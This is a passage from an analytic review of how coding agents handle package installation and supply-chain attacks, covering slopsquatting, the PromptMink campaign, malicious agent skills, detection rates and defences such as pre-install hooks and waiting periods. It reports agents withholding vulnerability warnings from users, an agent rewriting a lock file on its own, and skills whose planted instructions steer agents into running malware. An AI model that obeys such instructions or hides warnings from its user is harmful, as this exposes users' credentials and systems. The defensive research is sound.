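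Her figures for how rarely agents looked come mostly from a weak model, which was small enough to run on a single Apple computer and was used in 1,200 of the 1,920 trials. She also ran 216 trials with stronger models, and the most capable of them verified nothing.

A company that tests a model in one harness learns little about how safely the model will install packages in another. Even the same product may behave differently after an update to its standing instructions.

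### What changes when someone asks

Agents often failed to use security knowledge they had. Bagmar and Saraf gave three OpenAI models increasingly specific security instructions before asking them to set up a project. With no instruction, the models never caught an untrusted registry named inside a dependency file. They caught it in 33% of runs with a general reminder to be careful, 87% with an instruction to verify names and sources, and 93% with a detailed rule about registries. Each rate comes from only 15 runs.

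None of these instructions helped the agents catch vulnerable versions. But when the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions against known vulnerabilities, it caught a vulnerable package in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10 without the instruction. The agents seemed to need an instruction that named the kind of problem to look for, whereas a general request to focus on security was enough for many of the human code reviewers that Braz and colleagues tested.

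An agent may also recognise a bad package only when someone asks about it later. Sonnet installed a malicious package from an untrusted registry in 10 of 10 runs. When the researchers asked afterwards for a quick security review, it identified the package every time. The review came too late to prevent theft, but a user who reads it can replace stolen credentials. The researchers' pre-install check does not require anyone to ask for a review.

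### Agents and people in real projects

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined how often agents choose vulnerable versions of packages in ordinary work, which experiments with planted problems don't show. It covered 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub projects, from 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people. Whenever a pull request added or updated a package, the researchers checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public.

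Agents chose a package version with a known vulnerability in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%), compared with 659 of 40,110 (1.64%) for people. A fixed version was available more than 80% of the time for both groups. The agents' vulnerable choices were harder to fix, since 36.8% required an upgrade to a new major version, which may break the program, compared with 12.9% for people. However, critical flaws made up 23.3% of the vulnerabilities people introduced and 12.0% of those agents introduced.

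The researchers also calculated a net effect by subtracting the changes that introduced vulnerabilities from those that fixed them:

- Agents: 826 fixes − 924 introductions = −98
- People: 1,975 fixes − 659 introductions = +1,316

These totals suggest that agents made projects slightly less secure while people made them much more secure. People made 1,149 more fixes than agents and introduced vulnerabilities in 265 fewer changes, so fixes account for about four-fifths of the gap.

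The number of fixes depends heavily on the task. If developers updated old packages themselves and asked agents to write new features, people would make more fixes even if both groups chose versions equally well. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks. Their totals suggest that the tasks differed, because pull requests by people averaged nearly ten dependency changes and those by agents averaged fewer than two. A few large clean-ups by people could account for many of the fixes.

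Differences in the tasks could also explain part of the gap between 2.46% and 1.64%. For example, an agent working on an old program may have to choose an old version of a package because the program doesn't work with newer ones.

This comparison also mainly describes one company's product as it was more than a year ago. The underlying dataset ends on August 1, 2025, according to *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026). *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests and Claude Code only 459. Newer agents still sometimes choose outdated versions. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) found in *YUL* that Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 29% of runs, though never for npm or PyPI packages.

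### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for a model to recommend it again, which security researchers call slopsquatting. A developer who follows the recommendation, unlike one who mistypes a name, may have no correct name to compare it with.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 named packages that did not exist. In 576,000 pieces of code produced by the models, they found 205,474 different invented names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for models with openly available weights.

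*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model with openly available weights, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least among leading models. But the best model of 2026 did no better than the best of 2024, which had a rate of 3.59%.

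Churilov originally reported invented-name rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, then lowered them in November after checking every name against the live registries. Some names counted as invented were correct, because programs can refer to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. For example, scikit-learn is imported as sklearn.

The rates per answer were lower because many answers mentioned no package. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented name. Two of the five models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, were small versions, and the companies have released stronger models since the test.

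So far, few of these names seem to have been registered. Of the 2,282 names Churilov checked, 25 were registered within about six months, including at least one that carried malware. A list of names that all five models had invented was accidentally public during this time, but attackers do not appear to have used it much. Only one of the 104 such names counted in the final analysis was registered, though the numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect from the list being public. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before registries removed them.

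These rates probably overstate the problem for coding agents, because Churilov tested models that answered from memory. An agent can search a registry, and the install command fails if a package doesn't exist. In a small test by Bagmar and Saraf, a project used the Celery package without naming it in the setup instructions, and all seven models chose the right name in every run. But Celery is well known, so the test doesn't show how the models would do with obscure packages.

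Checking that a package exists does not catch an invented name once somebody has registered it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small, locally run models already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or imitations of other packages. An agent that finds one of these may conclude from its existence that it chose the right package.

### PromptMink

Attackers can also write packages that appeal to agents. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign named PromptMink by the security company ReversingLabs, where Pezo works. Over seven months, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, most of them on npm. ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

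The attackers divided the packages into two layers. The packages they wanted developers to choose offered useful functions for cryptocurrency programs, had detailed documentation and contained no malware. Their dependencies included many popular, harmless packages and a few malicious ones, which stole passwords and access keys. When npm removed one malicious package in October 2025, the attackers published a replacement the same day and made one of the clean packages depend on it. The clean packages could therefore keep building a reputation even as malicious ones were removed and replaced.

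On February 28, 2026, a change to a program that trades cryptocurrency added one of the clean packages, and that package brought in the malware. The change listed Claude Opus as a co-author. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Pezo also found a bot that described using the same package to create a cryptocurrency.

Pezo infers from the number of packages, the persuasive documentation and these two examples that the attackers were targeting agents. He also says the packages fooled agents more successfully than people, but gives no figures for how many of either installed them. The record of the February change shows that Claude took part, but not whether Claude or a person chose the package. A developer could easily have made the same choice, because the package worked and its own code was clean. The event-stream attacker also hid malicious code in a dependency, long before coding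 agents existed.

Agents make one part of this attack easier. As Pezo points out, attackers can test their documentation on a model before publishing it and revise it until the model recommends their package. They cannot test it this way on the particular developer they hope to fool.

### Malicious agent skills

Agents also install skills, which are written instructions for doing a task, sometimes with scripts attached. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) describes public registries that distribute skills with little security review. Once installed, a skill runs with the user's permissions.

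A malicious skill may not need any malicious code, because the agent can carry out harmful instructions itself. *MalSkillBench* (2026) explains that attackers describe the harmful actions as parts of the user's task, such as by calling password collection a step in "authentication setup". Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that a skill can act through any account the agent is already logged in to.

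Many of these attacks still rely on installing ordinary malware. *MalSkillBench* examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a registry for users of the OpenClaw agent. In 607 of them (86.3%), the instructions told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting the task. Most of the skills came from a few large campaigns, so this percentage does not measure how common the method is among attackers.

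Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely:

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, two registries, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi, ClawHub, first scan | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, ClawHub, February 2026 | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 8% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, ClawHub, April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

The security company Koi published its counts in *ClawHavoc* (2026), while the April figures come from *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026). The studies used different registries and methods. Liu and colleagues ran suspicious skills in isolation and counted only those whose harmful behaviour they could confirm, so they would have missed malware that stayed inactive during the test. A single attacker can also greatly change the percentages by publishing many copies. One attacker was responsible for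 54.1% of the malicious skills Liu and colleagues confirmed.

Registries remove malicious skills once someone identifies them. Of those that Liu and colleagues reported, 93.6% were gone within 30 days. Only 23 of the 627 from April were still identifiable on ClawHub in mid-July, all labeled malicious or suspicious.

Users have little information to help them judge a skill. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.86% of ClawHub skills had no stars and no comments, so users usually can't judge a skill by its reputation. Three security scanners also disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had examined.

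Malicious skills can take much longer to detect than malicious packages, as the case of one attacker who used both shows. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how, in July 2026, the attacker copied the skills of an AI tool called Paperclip to imitate the original project. The copies appeared on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel, and were harmless at first. On July 11, after installs had begun, the attacker added instructions that led agents to download and run malware. The attacker put them in a separate setup guide, so someone who read only a skill's main file would not have seen them.

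The attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI that month. Researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills remained available for three weeks and repeatedly appeared on the registry's list of popular skills. By August 2 they had more than 1.7 million recorded installs, but this figure counts repeated installs and combines several related skills, so the number of people who installed them is unknown. Nobody had raised the alarm before Zenity reported the skills, and Vercel and GitHub removed them and their source files within 12 hours of that report.

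### Where agents do better or worse than people

Agents are probably better than people at noticing misspelt package names in dependency lists. A developer can install everything in a list without opening it, whereas the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment read the names and caught the misspelling in all 270 runs. They did much worse when a list contained 377 misspelt names.

The strongest agents sometimes also inspect code that most people would install without reading. Opus 4.8 downloaded the package from the registry on the same machine without installing it, opened the files, found code that searched for passwords and keys, and refused to install the package. Other models in the experiment installed it and reported that setup was complete.

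Agents may be worse than people at choosing safe versions, but Singla and colleagues' comparison is too uneven to establish this. A clearer disadvantage is that agents sometimes don't pass security warnings on to the user. After installing packages, npm prints a notice about any known vulnerabilities. In 20 installations of vulnerable packages, Opus relayed the notice every time, while GPT-5.5 did so only once. A developer who ran the command would have had the notice on their screen, although they might have ignored it.

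People also know things that are not in a project's files. In the scenario with the altered settings file, Haiku 4.5 often quoted the untrusted registry's address but treated it as part of a company's internal network. An agent that has only the project's files may be unable to tell an untrusted registry from an internal one. A developer at the company could know whether the registry is the company's, but only if they see the address.

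## How much protection is lost

When an agent takes over the install command, the person who would have run it may lose the chance to notice a bad package and stop. People who install the same package later may also lose the warning they would have received from someone who noticed the problem. These losses depend on different things, so they need separate calculations. Researchers have not measured most of the inputs, so the worked examples use illustrative values except where a source is named.

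### The individual loss

Suppose there are N installs, and a fraction m of them would bring in a bad package if nobody stopped them. People catch a fraction h of the bad packages before any code runs, and agents catch a fraction a. If people do the installs, there are N × m × (1 − h) compromises, and if agents do them, there are N × m × (1 − a). The difference, N × m × (h − a), is the number of extra compromises from using agents, and a negative value means agents are safer.

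With a million installs and m at 1 in 10,000, there are 100 bad packages to catch. Suppose people catch 5% of them.

| Installer | Installs | Bad packages | Share caught | Compromises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 100 | 5% | 95 |
| Agents that catch nothing | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Agents that catch most | 1,000,000 | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Agents that catch nothing and install three times as often | 3,000,000 | 300 | 0% | 300 |

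In this example, removing the human pause adds 5 compromises, and tripling the number of installs adds another 200. If a person catches a share h of bad packages and an agent installs k times as often, the agent has to catch at least 1 − (1 − h)/k of them to keep the number of compromises from rising. If h is 5% and k is 3, the agent has to catch about 68%.

The loss of protection changes a lot if people catch more than 5%. Tschacher's experiment with misleading package names is consistent with people catching 14% or 91% of their mistakes. At 91%, people would suffer only 9 compromises, and agents that catch nothing would add 91. The survey by Hamer and colleagues doesn't establish how much people catch, because developers can read code without finding the malware in it. If the 24% of developers who often review dependencies reviewed every one and recognised malware half the time, reading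 would contribute 12% to h.

Using one catch rate for every kind of bad package also makes little sense. The poisoned litellm had the right name and came from the right registry, so hardly anyone installing it would have stopped, and using agents loses almost no protection. In the experiment by Bagmar and Saraf, agents caught a single misspelt name in a dependency list in every run, so people could not have done better there. But the agents caught an untrusted registry on the same machine in only 19% of runs. Whether that is a loss depends on how often people would notice the address, which nobody has measured.

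An m of 1 in 10,000 is probably too high for most packages. According to PyPI, users install litellm 15 to 20 million times a week and downloaded the poisoned versions about 119,000 times. Over a year, that is 1.1 to 1.5 bad installs in 10,000, and most packages are never attacked this way. A smaller m lowers all the totals proportionally, so agents that install three times as often and catch nothing still have about three times as many compromises as people.

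Attacks may be getting more common. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counts 37 attack campaigns from January to early June 2026, up from 14 in all of 2025. The true increase may be smaller, because a security company finds more attacks when it looks harder.

Agents may also face a higher m than people if attackers target the mistakes agents make. About 4% of the packages that recent models mention do not exist. Within six months, attackers or others had registered about 1% of the invented names that Churilov checked. If names that models invent often are as likely to be registered as names they invent rarely, a model answering from memory would recommend a newly registered name about 4 times in 10,000. It is unclear how many of these would be dangerous, because Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the 25 registered packages. One of the other three carried malware.

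### What share of installs agents perform

Registry logs do not show how many installs agents make. According to *Python Ecosystem Tool and Build Backend Statistics*, PyPI's logs record which program made each download and, since 2024, whether it ran in an automated build. An agent that runs pip on a laptop looks the same as a person who does. pip can attach a free-text note that could identify an agent, but *pre-PEP*, which proposes a standard format for this information, reports that PyPI's statistics apparently ignore the note.

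Amplifying (2026) provides the best current figure for agents' share of programming work. It found visible signs of an agent in 17.8% of a sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests on GitHub. Some agents leave no sign, so the true share may be higher. But pull requests are a poor measure of how much software agents install. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a new library, although the share was 2.8% for Python and 6.1% for C#. This is some evidence that agents don't constantly add packages. They may still install many, because an agent that sets up a fresh copy of a project installs all of the project's existing dependencies.

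Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne, in *Data deep dive #1*, found that downloads of 40 Python data science libraries grew by about 2.4% a month in the 16 months before Anthropic released Claude Code and by 5.4% a month in the 16 months after. Compounded, those rates multiply downloads by about 1.5 and 2.3. If agents caused all the extra growth, they made roughly 37% of downloads at the end of the period and raised total downloads to about 1.6 times what they would have been without agents, well short of the threefold increase in the table. The true share could be higher if agents also replaced installs that people used to make, or much lower if the growth had other causes. Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne warn that their data show only a correlation.

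Even before agents became common, most downloads happened without a person watching. Cloud providers account for more than 86% of downloads from Maven Central, the main registry for Java, according to Sonatype's *When OSS Growth Meets Gravity*. Much of this traffic comes from automated builds that fetch the same packages repeatedly. Scikit-learn has about 100 million downloads a month, while its website has 1.2 million monthly visitors (Estève, 2026, *PyPI in the face*). The most downloaded scikit-learn release in 2025 dated from Christmas 2021, so many of these installs would not have fetched a new malicious version.

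An agent that takes over an automated build removes no human check, because no person was reviewing those installs. Individual users can lose protection only on installs they would otherwise have made by hand, which may be a small share of the total.

### The collective loss

A person who installs a bad package may still protect others by noticing that something is wrong. If n people install the package and each independently notices with probability q, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

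Suppose there are 3,000 installs and q is 1 in 1,000. The next table shows the effect of replacing some of the people with agents that notice nothing.

| Installs by agents | Installs by people | Chance that someone notices | Average installs up to the first notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 18% | 2,460 | 91% | 1,220 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 78% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 300 | 26% | 10,000 |

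The last column is 1 divided by the product of q and the share of installs that people make. It assumes that installs continue until someone notices. The loss of protection is small when agents make a fifth of installs, which is roughly their visible share of pull requests, and becomes severe only when agents make most installs.

The effect of a tenfold delay depends on how popular the package is. Users downloaded the poisoned litellm about 780 times a minute, so 1,000 installs would take just over a minute and 10,000 would take 13 minutes. For a package with 100 installs a day, going from 1,000 installs to 10,000 would lengthen the wait from 10 days to 100. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, which usually have few users.

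The litellm attack gives a rough idea of q for malware that is easy to notice. PyPI received 13 reports from about 119,000 downloads, or about one for every 9,000. The rate for people at their own computers was probably higher, since many of the downloads must have been automated. But FutureSearch published a warning about four minutes after its engineer emailed PyPI, so some of the other reports may have come from people who had read the warning rather than found the malware themselves. q can be far lower for quiet malware. The credential stealer described in *CHASE* reached 37,100 downloads before anyone exposed it.

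"People" in this calculation means people who are using the machine, whether or not they typed the install command. The engineer who reported litellm hadn't typed it; his code editor fetched the package automatically. If an agent installs packages on a laptop while the owner is using it, the owner can still notice a problem. The table's 90% row applies if most installs happen on remote servers that nobody watches.

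### Why copies of an agent do not add up

Agents that can notice bad packages would not necessarily replace people one for one. The formula assumes that each one has an independent chance of noticing a bad package, but copies of an agent tend to notice or miss the same packages.

For eight of the problems in their experiment, Bagmar and Saraf ran each of nine combinations of harness and model ten times on the same project. In 56 of the 72 sets of ten runs, every run had the same result.

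The untrusted registry on the internet is the clearest case. Agents caught it in 30 of 90 runs, but three combinations caught it in all ten of their runs and the other six never caught it. Someone who picked a combination at random and ran ten copies would therefore have only a one-third chance of catching the problem, compared with 98% if each run had an independent one-third chance. Protection depends on the number of different kinds of agent, and even those may share weaknesses if their models learned from similar data.

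Ten runs are too few to rule out rare successes, though. A combination that catches an attack 10% of the time will miss it ten times in a row in about 35% of tests, and the people in the example needed a rate of only 0.1%. Real projects also vary more than repeated runs of one project. Thousands of agents may therefore provide some independent chances to catch an attack.

Most of the work agents do on public GitHub comes from one agent. Amplifying attributes 83% of 225.8 million agent commits and pull requests to Claude Code, although it counts different agents' work in different units. This need not remove all protection, because a less popular agent could still report an attack. If an agent with only 1% of installs always recognised an attack, it would encounter the malicious package, on average, by the package's 100th install.

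An agent that avoids a malicious package helps other users only if someone learns that the package is malicious. Some agents in the experiment avoided a fake copy of a public package because they had split the installation into separate commands to prevent version conflicts. They did not suspect an attack, so they had nothing to report. An agent that does recognise malware may tell only its own user, who may not read the message or pass it on.

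### Who reports malicious packages and how fast

Malicious packages used to remain available for months before anyone publicly reported them. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) examined such packages from 2015 to 2019 and found that they had been available for 209 days on average, with a median of 67 days. One npm package remained available for 1,216 days.

Some detection is now much faster. *IntelliRadar* (2024) describes a system that collects warnings about malicious packages from many sources. The system identified about 4,500 npm packages and 549 PyPI packages on the day of their release. Phoenix Security reports that the security company Socket detected the 34 packages of one 2026 campaign in under six minutes. In another attack that year, a malicious version of the command-line tool for Bitwarden, a password manager, was available for 93 minutes.

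These times describe only malware that somebody found. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* identified 219 malicious packages that were missing from two major databases. They had about 39,500 recorded downloads in total, an average of 180 each. If q is 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 180 people notices is about 16%. The true number of people was probably smaller, because downloads include automated copying.

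Anyone with a PyPI account can report malware through a web form, and trusted reporters can also send reports automatically (PyPI, 2024). PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, handling 66% within 4 hours and 92% within 24 hours (PyPI, 2025). It did not publish how many came from ordinary users and how many from security companies, so it is impossible to calculate how many reports would be lost if fewer people installed packages themselves.

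Individual attacks show that both groups matter. Openwall's (2026) litellm advisory credits the FutureSearch engineer, Callum McMahon, as the reporter. Attackers compromised telnyx in the same campaign. The first report of that attack arrived after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and reports from trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine nearly two hours later. Researchers have to piece together larger samples. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) covers 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, and its removal times come from advisories and written accounts of the attacks because registries no longer offer the malicious releases.

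A faster first report would prevent only some of the harm. PyPI took 72 minutes to quarantine litellm after the first report. If downloads were steady, about 56,000 of the 119,000 downloads happened in those 72 minutes. Removing the original source may not stop downloads either. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that malicious Go packages could remain available from a download service after their GitHub repositories had disappeared.

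### Whether scanners make human warnings unnecessary

Losing users' warnings may not matter much if automated scanners find the malware first. Scanners do find malware that nobody has reported. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a scanner that ran on new PyPI packages for 37 days found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day.

Suppose scanners promptly catch 80% of malicious packages, and users catch the rest with the probabilities in the table. Together, scanners and users would catch 99% of malicious packages if only people installed software, and 85% if agents made 90% of installs. That is a much smaller drop than the one from 95% to 26% for users alone, but the share that everyone misses still rises from 1% to 15%.

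This calculation assumes that malware which escapes scanners is no harder for users to notice than other malware. Attackers who design code to look harmless to a scanner will probably also try to keep it from slowing down a laptop. In that case, users would have caught few of the packages that scanners miss, and replacing users with agents would lose less protection. The litellm attack is a counterexample, because a programming mistake in the malware led a user to notice it before PyPI had received any report.

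### Whether agents could raise the alarm

Agents could also report problems themselves. Bagmar and Saraf did not ask their agents to do this, so their results don't show how well it would work. The FutureSearch investigation offers some evidence because Claude did much of the work after the engineer noticed the frozen laptop. Claude found the malware 27 minutes into the investigation, told the engineer whom to contact and drafted the public warning. The engineer concludes that developers without security training can now report malware much faster.

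This suggests that agents could increase q for the people who remain. To warn others, a person has to notice something odd and then trace it to a package. If agents raised the share of people who can trace a problem they notice from one in 20 to one in two, that would offset the loss of 90% of human installers.

However, the suspicion did not come from Claude, which repeatedly gave harmless explanations for the malicious command. An unattended agent that reached the same conclusion would probably have stopped investigating.

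Agents that are too suspicious would create a different problem by filing false reports. Sonatype counts about 805 billion downloads from PyPI in 2025. One false report per million downloads would have produced 805,000 reports that year, about 400 times as many as PyPI processed. The registry could group reports about the same package and give more weight to reporters with a good record, as it already does with its trusted reporters. But it would also need to know which reports came from copies of the same agent, since a thousand identical reports might reflect a single mistake.

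## Automatic checks before installation

Before an agent's install command runs, an ordinary program can check it. The program applies the same rules every time, but each rule checks only one kind of fact about a package, and different attacks require different checks. A name check can catch a misspelt package, but it would not have caught the poisoned litellm release, which had the right name and came from the right registry. The clearest warning sign in that case was that the release was only minutes old.

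### Checking the command itself

Bagmar and Saraf built their pre-install check after finding that agents missed most untrusted registries and every vulnerable version. It consists of about 400 lines of Python and works with Claude Code, which can run a user's own program, called a hook, before it carries out a command. The harness passes the command to the hook, which answers "allow" or "block". Anything other than a pip installation goes through untouched. For pip installations, the tool asks seven questions:

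1. Does the name differ from a popular package's by one character, two swapped letters, or only its hyphens and dots?
2. Does PyPI have a package with this name?
3. Did the package first appear less than 30 days ago?
4. Does the command use a registry outside a short trusted list, or turn off the check of a server's identity?
5. Do the dependency files mentioned in the command point to another registry?
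6. Does the command switch pip to a different settings file?
7. Does a requested version have a published vulnerability that another release fixes?

A single warning blocks the command. The agent receives the reasons and can correct the command or ask the user. If the problem is a vulnerable version, the message includes the lowest version that fixes it. The tool ignores vulnerabilities that have no fix, since upgrading would not help. This avoids pointless warnings, but the user gets no hint that a different package might be a better choice.

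The tool caught ten of the eleven scenarios it was designed for. It missed the error message that recommended an unrelated package, because that package exists on PyPI and nothing about it looks wrong. The source of the recommendation was suspicious, but the tool doesn't examine sources. All the agents refused that package, so combining the tool with any one of them would have covered all eleven scenarios.

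This result shows that a short program can recognise these attacks, but Bagmar and Saraf wrote the checks with these scenarios in mind, so it is unclear how many other attacks the program would stop. They call the tool a "feasibility demonstration" and note that a real attacker would adapt. The tool is public, so attackers can study it. Bagmar and Saraf's outline of the tool treats a registry as trusted if its address contains a trusted name anywhere. If the tool itself works this way, an attacker could pass the check by putting "pypi.org" at the start of a longer address they control. That would be easy to fix, but the number of similar gaps will remain unknown until people try to get past the tool.

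Some installations bypass the checks because the tool reads pip commands, while other commands install whatever a project's files list without naming a package. litellm reached the FutureSearch engineer's laptop through a launcher of this kind. Even a direct pip request for litellm would probably have passed, because the third question is about the age of the package, not the age of the release. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that a finished version should examine the full set of packages about to be installed. This would cover commands that don't name a package, but the tool would still not flag a new release of an old package for being new.

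In a test for false alarms, the name and source checks flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages (0.5%). Each of the five has a name one character away from that of another popular package, as tomli is from toml. Someone who installed 44 of the 1,000, chosen at random, would have about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm. A list of exceptions for those five names would prevent these false alarms. Popular packages trigger few warnings because they are rarely new and come from PyPI. A company that uses its own registry, or a developer who tries new packages, would get more warnings.

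### Approved lists

An approved list blocks everything except what someone has already accepted. The list can contain registries, package names or exact versions, and more specific lists take more work to maintain.

Bagmar and Saraf propose a graded list of registries. An agent could install from PyPI, with warnings about known vulnerabilities, and from private registries the company has set up. It would need a person's confirmation for any unknown registry and could never use an unencrypted connection. They found no agent or package manager with such a scheme built in. A related control exists for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs from reusable components, many written by strangers. GitHub (2025) added a policy that lets administrators block particular components and require projects to identify the rest by a hash, a short code computed from their exact contents.

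A list of approved package names reliably stops misspelt and invented names, because neither will be on it. It doesn't help when attackers take over a package on the list, as they did with axios, which most companies that used it would have approved.

The main difficulty with a list of approved packages is deciding what to do about packages that are not on it. The security company Bloom Security estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). If 2% of these were not on the list, 100 developers would generate about 700 requests a month. Reviewers might start approving requests without reading them, and the list would then include whatever the agents had requested.

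### Fixed versions

Projects often accept a range of versions of a dependency, such as any compatible release after 1.0.0. A lock file records the exact version to install and a hash of each package file. If a package file's contents have changed, its hash no longer matches and the package manager won't install it.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026. A script in an agent skill names a dependency without fixing its version. At the time of review, the dependency is harmless or does not exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the script fetches it on its next run, although no file in the skill has changed. Reviewers cannot find the malware because it has not been published when they check the skill. Fixing the version would keep the script on the harmless release.

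A matching hash proves only that the file is the one someone recorded earlier. If that file was malicious, installing from the lock file will install it again. Pinning a package to an exact version also preserves that version's flaws. Bagmar and Saraf searched GitHub for projects that had pinned recent vulnerable releases of 20 popular packages, and found 155,000 for Python and 519,000 for npm. These counts are approximate and probably include many abandoned projects.

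The protection also disappears if the agent is allowed to rewrite the lock file. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a case from the litellm attack in which a coding agent decided to update the lock file of an experimental machine-learning project. The update fetched and ran the malware. The company's monitoring did not cover the project, and the infection was discovered because of an unusual load on the system. It would be safer to let the agent install from the lock file but require separate approval to change it.

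Package authors can pin their own dependencies to exact versions too, which slows the spread of a malicious release to everyone who uses their packages. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) simulated this across npm and found that if 100 carefully chosen packages did so, malicious updates would spread nearly 30% less on average. But two packages may then require different versions of the same dependency, which causes conflicts or leaves duplicate copies in the program. Security fixes would also spread more slowly, since each of the 100 packages would need a new release to pass one on.

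### Waiting periods

A waiting period determines when a project should accept the next version, which a lock file doesn't do, but few package managers offered waiting periods until recently. In the table, the dates when support arrived come from Nesbitt, and the defaults come from JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* and GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

| Tool | Support since | Wait if the user sets nothing |
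|---|---|---|
| pnpm (JavaScript) | September 2025 | 1 day, from version 11 |
| Yarn (JavaScript) | September 2025 | 1 day in recent versions |
| npm (JavaScript) | February 2026 | None |
| uv (Python) | December 2025 | None |
| pip (Python) | January 2026 for a fixed date, later for a number of days | None |
| Bundler (Ruby) | June 2026 | None |
| Cargo (Rust) | August 2026, in test versions only | None |
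| Dependabot (update tool) | July 2025 | 3 days, since July 2026 |

Support for Go and PHP's Composer was still under discussion, and Nesbitt found no sign of it for Maven or Gradle, the main tools for Java.

A wait blocks an attack if someone finds the malware before the wait ends. Woodruff examined ten attacks on open source packages. In eight of them, the malicious release was available for less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided most of them. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviews 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and reaches a similar conclusion, although it gives no exact count. One of its examples is a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and around a dozen other npm packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for about two hours.

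Waiting even a short time before installing a new release can prevent a lot of harm. npm removed the malicious axios releases within three hours, but Google still had to help affected customers in at least 13 countries. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* calculates that a one-day wait would have blocked that attack, and the same is true of litellm. But the event-stream malware was available for 52 days and the XZ backdoor for 33, so both would have outlasted the fixed 21-day wait that Snyk's update tool imposes.

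Lists of past attacks probably overstate how well waiting works. They include only malware that somebody found, and attacks on popular packages are noticed quickly. The credential stealer described in *CHASE* stayed on PyPI for more than three years. Attackers can also adapt to a wait by leaving their code inactive for a week or two, as long as scanners don't recognise it.

### Who finds the malware while everyone waits

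Scanners partly answer Paterson's objection that people who wait depend on others getting hacked first. Elastic's monitoring tool, for example, would have flagged the malicious axios release even if nobody had installed it.

litellm is the harder case, because the first person to find the malware was a victim. Suppose that everyone had waited three days and no scanner had recognised it. The engineer's laptop would then have frozen on March 27 instead of March 24, and the wait would only have postponed the attack. A universal wait helps with malware that scanners and researchers can find unaided, but for the rest it just delays the moment when users can start to notice.

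People do not all wait equally long, so those who wait longer still benefit from those who install earlier. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had set a wait between July 2025 and April 2026, and most of those chose seven days. These projects are better protected than they would be if everybody copied them. As longer waits become the default, security companies will need to run more new releases in isolated test environments to replace the early users. An agent could run these tests too, if it reports what it finds.

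Tanaka and colleagues also found that an automatic warning from another tool had prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. Software that suggests or sets a wait may therefore be more effective than advice to developers. Dependabot's new default wait probably protects many projects whose maintainers have never considered one.

### Gaps in a waiting period

Dependabot's wait applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes. An agent that runs npm install in the same project can still fetch a release published ten minutes ago, unless npm has its own wait. Renovate's *minimum release age* recommends setting a wait in both the update tool and the package manager, partly because an update tool may not control the versions of transitive dependencies.

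Mistakes in the settings can go unnoticed. One project that Tanaka and colleagues examined had written "default: 4" where Dependabot expected "default-days: 4", so the four-day wait had no effect. According to Nesbitt, Dependabot also counts the wait for GitHub Actions from the date of the underlying code change instead of the release date, so a component that its author finished 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait.

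A wait can also block packages that carry little risk. JFrog, which makes software for running private registries, warns its customers that the new default one-day waits in pnpm and Yarn also apply to packages from their own registry. A team that fixes its own package in the morning may be unable to install the fix until the next day. Bundler avoids this by letting users set a different wait for each registry.

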